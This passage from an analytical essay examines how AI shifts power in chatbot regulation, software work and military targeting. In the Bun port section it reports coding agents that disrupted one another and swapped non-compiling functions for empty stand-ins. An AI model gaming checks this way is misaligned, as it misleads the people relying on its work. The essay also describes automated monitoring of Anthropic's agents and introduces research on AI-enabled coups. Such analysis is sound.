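Agencies may also ask for the system prompt, the content filters, the results of political bias tests and any changes the developer made to satisfy another government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

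The guidance has no equivalent of China's 90 per cent threshold. Each agency decides what counts as a slanted answer, and a vendor can satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing its choices. This gives developers far more freedom than the Chinese rules do, but officials could also treat opinions they dislike as bias.

Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Defense has written the principles into standard contract language and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed in March 2026 that contractors ensure their systems did not intentionally encode ideological judgments, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*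 (2026). The final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops most of this language and requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity.

In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, said the changes reflect how unworkable the principles are, both technically and contractually. The clause still reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant.

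The order might also affect chatbots that the government does not buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump encouraged all American companies to follow the order's lead. In FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan stirs confusion* (2025), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics argued that federal purchasing can put strong pressure on product design, especially at small firms that depend on government buyers. This is plausible, but a company can also give its federal customers a different system prompt and leave the public version unchanged. Someone would have to ask a model the same political questions before and after its developer signed a federal contract to find out which had happened, and the guidance does not require this comparison.

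### When the company decides

The executive order was a response to decisions companies had made. According to the order, one major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in the images it produced, and another would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. The order doesn't name either model, but it attributes the first model's changes to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy.

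These examples show that a private company can set a chatbot's outlook without being required to by law or having to consult the public, and a change to the system prompt can reach every user the same day. The errors were unusually easy to see, since anyone can notice that a Viking looks wrong. A consistent slant in how a chatbot describes a tax policy or a strike is much harder to notice, because each user sees only a few answers and has little to compare them with.

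Companies can lose dissatisfied customers, a check that the Chinese state largely avoids. This risk probably deters crude propaganda more than it deters a slant that most customers share.

### Censors, editors and teachers

A government that wanted to control what people read used to need many helpers. Censors checked the pages, editors decided what to print, and teachers taught children the approved history. Any of them could be lazy, sympathetic or brave. An editor could put an awkward fact in the last paragraph, and a teacher could close the classroom door and say what she really thought.

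AI replaces much of the censors' routine work. Classifiers and keyword lists can check far more text than people could read, and they have no private opinions about it. The Chinese standards still require people to label examples, review the labels and monitor the service, in numbers that suit the service's size. These workers have little power to refuse. Under the 2024 standard, companies test their labellers, retrain them regularly and can withdraw their permission to work. A reviewer could also catch a labeller who secretly approved forbidden answers.

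The small group who write the labelling rules and the system prompt are more like editors. AI amplifies their work, and an engineer who disobeys can alter answers for millions of people before anyone notices. The executives who sign the safety report have heavy legal duties, so they seem unlikely to refuse openly, but they can do the minimum that the test requires. The state also relies on their companies for expertise, as the companies' role in drafting the standards shows.

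Teachers are the hardest of the three to replace. They know their pupils, see them every day and keep order, and a government that wants loyal citizens still needs them for that. However, a pupil who asks a chatbot about history at home gets an answer that no teacher has had the chance to qualify. This does the government no harm if the chatbot follows the official account more closely than the teacher does, and a teacher who departs from that account may now have to contradict the chatbot as well.

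Chatbots do not always follow the government's rules either. China's standard allows up to one in ten test answers to contain a listed risk, and an error rate that high would have ended most editors' careers. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the test questions are meant to provoke bad answers. Still, it suggests that a government that replaces its editors with AI removes a few people who might disobey on purpose but has to accept that the system will sometimes break the rules by accident.

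In the United States, the government instead needs contracting officers to write the terms and federal employees to report answers they think are biased. Developers can decline to sell, though doing so has consequences. MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI* reports that the government cut off Anthropic in a dispute over military and surveillance uses.

### One order, millions of conversations

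Mann's distinction between authoritative and diffused power does not quite fit any of this. In China, the rules pass down a chain of command from ministries to companies to engineers, and this power is authoritative because everyone in the chain knows they are obeying. The influence is diffused among users, who receive no order. A user asks about a historical event, gets a fluent answer and perhaps repeats it to a friend.

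Churches have long combined the two as well. The Catholic Church settled doctrine in Rome, and thousands of priests explained it in villages where people then took it for granted. But each priest could soften the doctrine, misunderstand it or start a heresy. A chatbot removes most of these intermediaries, so commands from the centre are transmitted more reliably. The centre can also revise them without calling a council, but its mistakes reach everyone at once. The result is again extensive power with very little intensity.

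The number of people who receive such answers doesn't show how much the answers change their beliefs. TC260's tests measure what the model says, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what its users think afterwards. The persuasion experiments don't answer the question either, because they tested attempts to change people's minds on a chosen issue. The effect is harder to notice when a chatbot leaves a massacre out of a history lesson, because someone who has never heard of the massacre has no reason to ask about it.

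### Rival models, altered models and distrust

Users who dislike one chatbot's answers can try another if the state allows it. American users have many to choose from, and the executive order doesn't restrict what they use at home. China controls the alternatives much more tightly. The 2023 measures let its internet regulator arrange technical action against foreign services that break the rules, and the 2024 standard requires companies that build on someone else's base model to use one registered with the authorities. Chinese users can switch between competing companies, but those companies must all pass much the same test, so competition improves the product more than it widens the range of political answers.

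Open-weight models are harder for a censor to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and change it. A user can immediately discard the company's system prompt and filters. It is harder to change what the model learned from its training data. Further training can do this, but it takes skill, and the user has to know what is missing. Censorship in the training data may therefore survive in copies that people run outside China.

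The 2025 Chinese standard deals with part of this problem. A company that supplies a model to run on a user's own device must include a safety module that screens the answers with a keyword list, keeps logs and receives updates whenever the device goes online. This should work for a phone with a built-in assistant, but it is unlikely to stop a programmer who has downloaded only the weights. Few people will go to that trouble, though, so a government can still control most of what the public hears.

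American rules are looser here as well. Agencies that obtain a model under a free, open-source licence don't have to apply the contract requirements, although Vought tells them to check the model against the two principles before using it.

Distrust may limit a chatbot's influence even where people have no good alternative. A reputation for bias makes a chatbot less persuasive, and repeated refusals to discuss politics make its bias easy to see. The Chinese rule that a model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of acceptable questions reduces this problem for the state, because a user who gets a courteous, detailed and mostly accurate answer has less reason to suspect that something is missing. People who already distrust the government may still assume that it influences the answers, as many readers of state newspapers did. Even if they discount what the chatbot tells them, they still lack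 the facts it left out.

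## Economic power: software work done by AI agents

Programmers have usually had more power over their employers than most workers have, because their skills are scarce and a newcomer may need months to learn a company's code. AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with limited human direction, now write much of the code at some companies. If agents reduce workers' power over employers, programmers should be among the first affected.

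### Moving Bun to a new language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into another programming language, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. Bun, which Sumner created, is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Programmers who use Zig must manage the computer's memory themselves, and memory mistakes had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs.

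He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he ran about 50 automated workflows. Typically, one agent wrote or corrected code, two others reviewed it for faults, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. At the busiest times, 64 agents worked at once.

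The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the translated code worked yet. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, and then fixing failed tests. Early on, some agents ran commands that disrupted the others' work. Later, some replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner watched for problems like these and changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

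Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in presenting the translation as a success. But the new version is in use. The programmer Simon Willison searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun; he published the command he used (Willison, 2026). Sumner lists 19 bugs that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that the new version no longer has.

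Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do this work. At 250 working days a year, that is 750 person-days, or 714 lines per person per day, which is fast by ordinary standards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company. Before the company pushed its developers to use AI, each submitted about 21 pull requests (batches of changes to the shared code) a month. The median pull request had 35 lines. Over about 14 active days a month, that makes roughly 50 lines a day, though the true average must be higher because a few pull requests are very large.

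| Assumed lines per person per day | Engineer-years for Bun | AI cost per engineer-year replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | $3,900 |
| 100 | 21 | $7,700 |
| 250 | 9 | $19,000 |
| 714 (Sumner's estimate) | 3 | $55,000 |

Halving the assumed speed doubles the labour, so the estimate varies about fourteenfold across these assumptions. The low end seems more likely, because translators copy an existing design rather than inventing one. The cost comparison depends much less on these assumptions. Sumner puts the AI bill at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Even on his own labour estimate, that is cheaper than human labour if an engineer costs more than $55,000 a year.

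The bill excludes Sumner's time, the work of checking and repairing the code after the merge, and Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million separate checks. Without those tests, the agents would have had no reliable way to tell whether the new code behaved like the old.

None of these engineer-years represents a lost job. Sumner says his team would never have done the work by hand, because it would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes. They would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. But the port may still have weakened the bargaining position of programmers who specialize in a particular language. Until recently, according to Sumner, a project like Bun could not realistically change its language once it had chosen one. A company in that position depends on people who know the language. If it can switch in 11 days, it depends on them less, even if they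 all keep their jobs.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of production code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company considers the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's contributions and because other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

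Outsiders can't check these numbers. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed earlier reports, in 2025, that AI was already writing 90 per cent of the company's code. Figures from elsewhere are much lower. Fortune (2026) cites about 30 per cent at Microsoft in April 2025 and a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29 per cent of Python functions by American users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI and finds traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests, which is a minimum because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. The figures come from different dates and count different things, but AI probably writes a much larger share of the code at Anthropic than at most software companies.

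AI can write a large share of a company's code without raising output by as much. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports a more cautious judgment from August that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

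In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". This share was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at the next level down, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

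These ratings are less objective than a count of lines of code. Anthropic drew them from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If the ratings are accurate, Anthropic needs people's approval more than their labour for 26 per cent of its AI R&D work.

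Supervision of the agents is also mostly automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, but human reviewers received only about 50 of them.

### A company that doubled its output

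A study by He and colleagues provides a better test of what agents do for an ordinary company, because it analysed the company's records and no company staff took part in the analysis. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

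The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same period among others at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose only about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the increase came over months of use.

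The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted the tools, gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also call their results an upper bound for the industry, because this company didn't limit spending and had many new projects.

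Checking the extra code was harder than writing it. The total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company mostly filled the gap with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

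Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The researchers could not measure slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

The decline in human review may not be general. Among the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, the same as before agents came into use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. The exception was a group the researchers call "fleet operators", whose review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

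### From code to finished software

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured their output at several stages, from single lines of code to finished releases. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person who had been equally active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

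| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code rose most and releases least, which is a good reason to discount Anthropic's eightfold increase. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that people still do in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while at a very high elasticity either could replace the other.

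A simplified version of their model shows how severe a limit this is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human work needed to turn it into a product, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, final output is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling C while H stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and no increase in C alone can raise it by more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with any weights there is a limit to how far more code alone can raise output. Only more human work, or AI that takes over some of that work, can raise that limit.

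A lack of users may also limit the gains. Developers have released more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

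The low elasticity seems to help workers, because an employer with more code than it can check badly needs its reviewers, but the bottleneck also gives the employer a reason to automate review too. The company in He and colleagues' paper did so within months. Anthropic also found that human review was slowing it down, and it has Claude check proposed changes to its code. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. Reviewers are likely to keep their leverage only while employers care about the bugs that automated review misses.

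### Jobs and leverage

Programmers have leverage when an employer would suffer if they left or went on strike. This leverage can shrink even if they keep their jobs, and it can grow even as their numbers fall. Productivity figures don't show whether it has grown or shrunk, because they measure what Mann calls collective power, and leverage is distributive power.

These studies show little sign of job losses. At the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests grew 3.1-fold overall and 2.09-fold per developer, which implies about 50% more contributors. Some of them may have been existing staff who had rarely written code, so the increase doesn't measure hiring, but agents clearly hadn't replaced most of the company's developers. Agents also do some work that, like the Bun port, nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at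 Anthropic, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

Young programmers have more to fear because agents are best at small, well-specified repairs. Anthropic describes a typical career as starting with such repairs and leading, years later, to decisions about what the team should build. Although He and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers, a company may still decide it needs fewer juniors if agents can do their tasks. A drop in hiring wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, since remote work, for example, may also reduce hiring by making beginners harder to train. If companies do stop training beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced people who can judge what agents produce, and those people will be in a strong position.

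Applying the three questions gives a clearer answer about leverage. A software company used to need programmers to write its code, others to review it, and managers to choose the work. It still needs people to choose problems, decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends, which Anthropic says AI does less well than people. But it needs far fewer hours of people writing code, and one Anthropic employee had written none for about five months. Agents have therefore substituted for much of the labour of writing code, and they amplify the people who direct that work.

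Refusing to use AI at work is already risky. He and his colleagues note that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI tools, and that Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee.

AI agents have made an engineer's threat to quit stronger in one way and weaker in others. Sumner mattered more to the Bun port than any one member of a three-person team would have, because he supervised all of it. But he could have held up the project only during the 11 days it took, whereas a team would have had a year in which to do so. The written guide also contained much of what a replacement would need. The engineers with the most lasting leverage may be those who look after old code. In the parts of the codebase written before 2022, He and colleagues found a gain of only about 12 per cent,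 too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 44 per cent in newer parts.

None of these studies includes a strike, which would test the matter properly. Software keeps running when programmers walk out, so their main threat is that nobody will repair it or add to it. Agents weaken that threat, especially since managers, who would usually stay at work, had the largest gains of any group. Their output of pull requests rose by about 86 per cent, from a low base, when they adopted AI. Managers could probably keep routine repairs going for a while, but a serious failure in an old system would be harder for them to fix.

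Strikes also require workers to trust one another. Another Anthropic employee described how colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, which created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". People now ask Claude, which is faster and leaves nobody owing anything. This is one person's impression, but it suggests a loss that output figures would not measure. Programmers who work mainly with agents might struggle to organise even within one office, as well as over the wide areas Mann had in mind.

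Employees can also attract attention by resigning. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 helped drive a surge of anxiety about the dangers of AI. He had accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The company could replace his labour, but an agent could not have made the same protest, because people listened to him partly as an insider who had given up his job. This leverage is more ideological than economic, and probably few programmers at ordinary companies have much of it.

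### Managers, owners and model suppliers

Managers are the first to gain power from AI agents. A manager who wanted a new feature used to have to persuade an engineer to build it, and the engineer could say it would take a month. Now the manager can ask an agent to try, and will at least find out whether the engineer was exaggerating. But managers are employees too, and a company with fewer engineers needs fewer managers.

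Owners gain more if they can get the same work from a smaller staff. Anthropic, which sells the tools, says a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. The owner would then have a much smaller wage bill, but each resignation would remove 1 per cent of the staff instead of 0.1 per cent. A staff of 100 is also easier to organise than one of 1,000. An owner would be safest if any employee could take over another's agents at short notice. Owners may not keep the savings, because their competitors can buy the same agents. If more companies release software for the same number of users, prices will tend to fall and customers will get much of the benefit.

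Suppliers of AI models are already collecting growing payments. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. At about $10,000 per developer per year, the tool still costs much less than a programmer, so the company keeps most of any saving on labour for now. A supplier could take more of that saving by raising its prices once the company had dismissed its programmers.

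A company that can change supplier has some protection against this. The company in the study relied mainly on a coding tool called Cursor in early 2025, brought in Claude Code that summer and had dropped Cursor by February 2026. Changing tools was easy while its developers still understood the code and could work without either. A company that had lost those people could still switch suppliers, but it would always need at least one. That supplier could cut off thousands of agents with a single decision, without the organising that programmers need to do before they can strike.

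## Military power: targeting software and self-guiding drones

A general needs a staff to choose targets and plan attacks, and troops to carry out the attacks. AI now does part of both jobs. The United States uses it mainly in headquarters, where software helps a small staff select targets quickly. Ukraine puts it on small drones, which can then fly the last stretch to a target without a pilot's help.

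### From sensor data to an approved strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. The project's main product, Maven Smart System, is a software platform from the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that the platform has roughly 80,000 users across the US military, the intelligence agencies and NATO allies. People are still involved in nearly every step.

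| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Puts feeds from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map | Search and filter the map |
| Finding targets | Draws yellow boxes around possible targets | Check the labels |
| Choosing targets | Shows friendly forces and civilians in the area | Reject unlawful targets and rank the rest |
| Matching weapons | Ranks the available weapons by time, distance and fuel | Pick one |
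| Approval | Carries the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
| Strike | Passes the order to the unit | Fire |
| Assessment | Shows live footage and stores damage reports | Judge the damage |

The software saves the most time at the start, when analysts gather data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Staff also had to move each target by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Palantir has since added large language models, which let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

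The best-known measure of how much staff targeting software saves comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and is considered by many the most efficient in American military history.

The comparison probably overstates the reduction in staff, because the 20 people were taking part in an exercise, while the cell in Iraq was fighting a war. The count of 20 also leaves out the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped to develop the system. When bad weather made an algorithm less accurate, for example, soldiers noticed the problem but needed the developers to fix it. Still, even a tenfold reduction would remove most of the staff that a commander used to need.

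Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A Central Command spokesman told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI did the first screening of incoming data, freeing human analysts to verify it and do the harder analysis.

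CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign's opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, which the American military carried out without Maven. The two claims may measure different things, and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began. But if a large enough staff could once organise strikes on half this scale, Maven's main contribution may be to reduce the staff and time needed.

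AI also helped the people doing the fighting. According to Brennan, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is amplification, since the aircraft still needed crews.

On the first day a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that the reported causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so outsiders could not tell how much the software contributed. If the reports are right, human checks were in place but failed.

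Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, said such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI can speed up that type of error, and that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

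There is little good evidence on Maven's accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early use of the system in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes older tests in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Newer versions are presumably better, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

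Faster targeting did not win the war. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Its leader by then was the son of the supreme leader killed in the opening strikes. Maven makes it easier to punish an enemy, but it does not help with the problem Mann saw in Iraq, which was finding local people willing to run a government that Washington would prefer.

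### Whether a commander's staff can refuse

A commander who wanted to strike hundreds of targets a day used to need a very large staff. Each member had little say, but many of them handled the plan and could object, delay it or tell a journalist. With Maven, the commander still needs analysts to check labels, officers to choose targets, superiors to approve them and engineers to maintain the software. AI has replaced most of the people who gathered and copied data, and it increases what those who remain can do.

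These people can legally refuse, and soldiers have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. Refusing takes knowledge as well as courage. An analyst who has only a minute can see that the yellow box contains a building, but may not have time to find out whether it has become a school. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) questions for similar reasons whether "meaningful human control" is realistic once people and algorithms make decisions together.

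Maven gives tens of thousands of users the same map and tools, so if one team refused to do its work, a commander could probably pass it to another. If nobody else could do the job, each member of a staff of 20 would be harder to do without than each member of a staff of 2,000, but with so many other users available, a refusal would have to spread through many teams before it stopped a campaign.

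Employees of suppliers can refuse too. In 2018, more than 3,000 staff at Google, Maven's original AI contractor, signed a letter against the work, and several engineers resigned. Google did not renew the contract. This was one of the most successful refusals by technology workers, but Palantir took over and the project grew. When Anthropic later refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, which Maven's users relied on, the Pentagon responded by looking for other suppliers.

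### The last stretch of a drone's flight

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its army wants to replace them with machines in direct combat. Its most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Many of these drones carry explosives and blow up on impact.

The last part of a drone's flight is the hardest. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which cut the link between pilot and drone within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Video may arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

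The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and confirms it. An AI guidance module about the size of a bar of soap, containing a small computer and sometimes a camera, then locks on to the target's image and steers the drone towards it. If the module locks on before the drone comes within range of a jammer, it can keep steering towards the target without a link to the pilot. One system, ZIR, locks on from about a kilometre away. Another, VGI-9, can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

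CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, gives hit rates with and without this guidance. If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate.

| Type of flight | Hit rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Manual, with a highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
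| With AI guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

These averages fit CSIS's report that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. They also show that AI helps ordinary pilots much more than the best ones, so it partly replaces skill. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell these modules. It doesn't describe a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without AI, so the true gain could be smaller. A hit means the drone struck within a "reasonable radius", so a hit may damage a tank without destroying it. Individual accounts support the finding. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot who hit what looked like a Russian tank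 about 20 kilometres away says he would never have reached it without AI.

### More drones, but an unknown share with AI

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* in June 2025, and the title was a fair description at the time. Guidance modules have since gone into mass production, and The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) prices one of them at $50 to $100. At that price, Ukraine should be able to afford them for many more drones.

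Drone strikes of all kinds have become much more common. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, according to *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (Military Times, 2026). *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that the count for 2026 had passed a million by mid-July, and that the monthly total nearly doubled from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June.

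In January, the ministry said the drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of targets destroyed, and in July it said they accounted for about 90 per cent of targets struck. In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had resigned as defence minister in July, called for an "Army of Robots" and said drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

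The percentages don't all measure the same thing, and none of them separates drones with AI guidance from the rest. Units also earn points toward equipment for confirmed hits, so they have a reason to film every success. The figures are good evidence that drones now do most of the killing, but they give little indication of how much AI contributes.

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russian defenders had surrendered. The machines were not necessarily autonomous, since people remotely controlled the robots in a similar attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024.

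### Pilots, infantry and workshops

Ukraine's army still needs infantry to take and hold ground and gun crews to support them, and it now also needs skilled drone pilots. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general cited by Military Times, says the fighting around Pokrovsk shows that drones cannot replace a soldier holding ground. So far AI has mainly replaced the pilot's skill in the last stretch of a drone's flight, and it lets each pilot do more.

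Drones also need more people behind the front. Fitting a ZIR module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. The defence ministry relied on volunteers and private companies to label some of the images that train the software. When Russian troops invent a new decoy or form of camouflage, engineers have to retrain the models. Ukraine assembles nearly all its own drones, but many of the parts are made in China, which has banned the sale of key components to Ukraine.

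Ukraine's practice leaves the decision to attack with a person, so a pilot can refuse by not confirming a target. But one pilot's refusal does little to hinder the army if a replacement can learn the job in a day. AI also makes quiet refusal harder. When four out of five drones missed, no commander could tell an unwilling pilot from an unlucky one, but a pilot who keeps missing will stand out when guided drones hit three times out of four. A pilot who has second thoughts also can't call off the attack once the drone has locked on and the link is gone.

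The infantry are in a stronger position, because Ukraine is short of them and has no machine that can hold a trench for months. Workshops and suppliers can also withhold what the army needs, though most Ukrainian ones have strong reasons to want their country to win. They would have much more reason to refuse if the army were fighting a war of conquest abroad or had been ordered to attack fellow citizens.

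### Moscow in August 1991

The gravest concern about automated forces is how a ruler might use them at home. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the soldiers and officials it would once have needed. The AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with coups that don't use AI, including a failed one in the Soviet Union that shows why soldiers matter.

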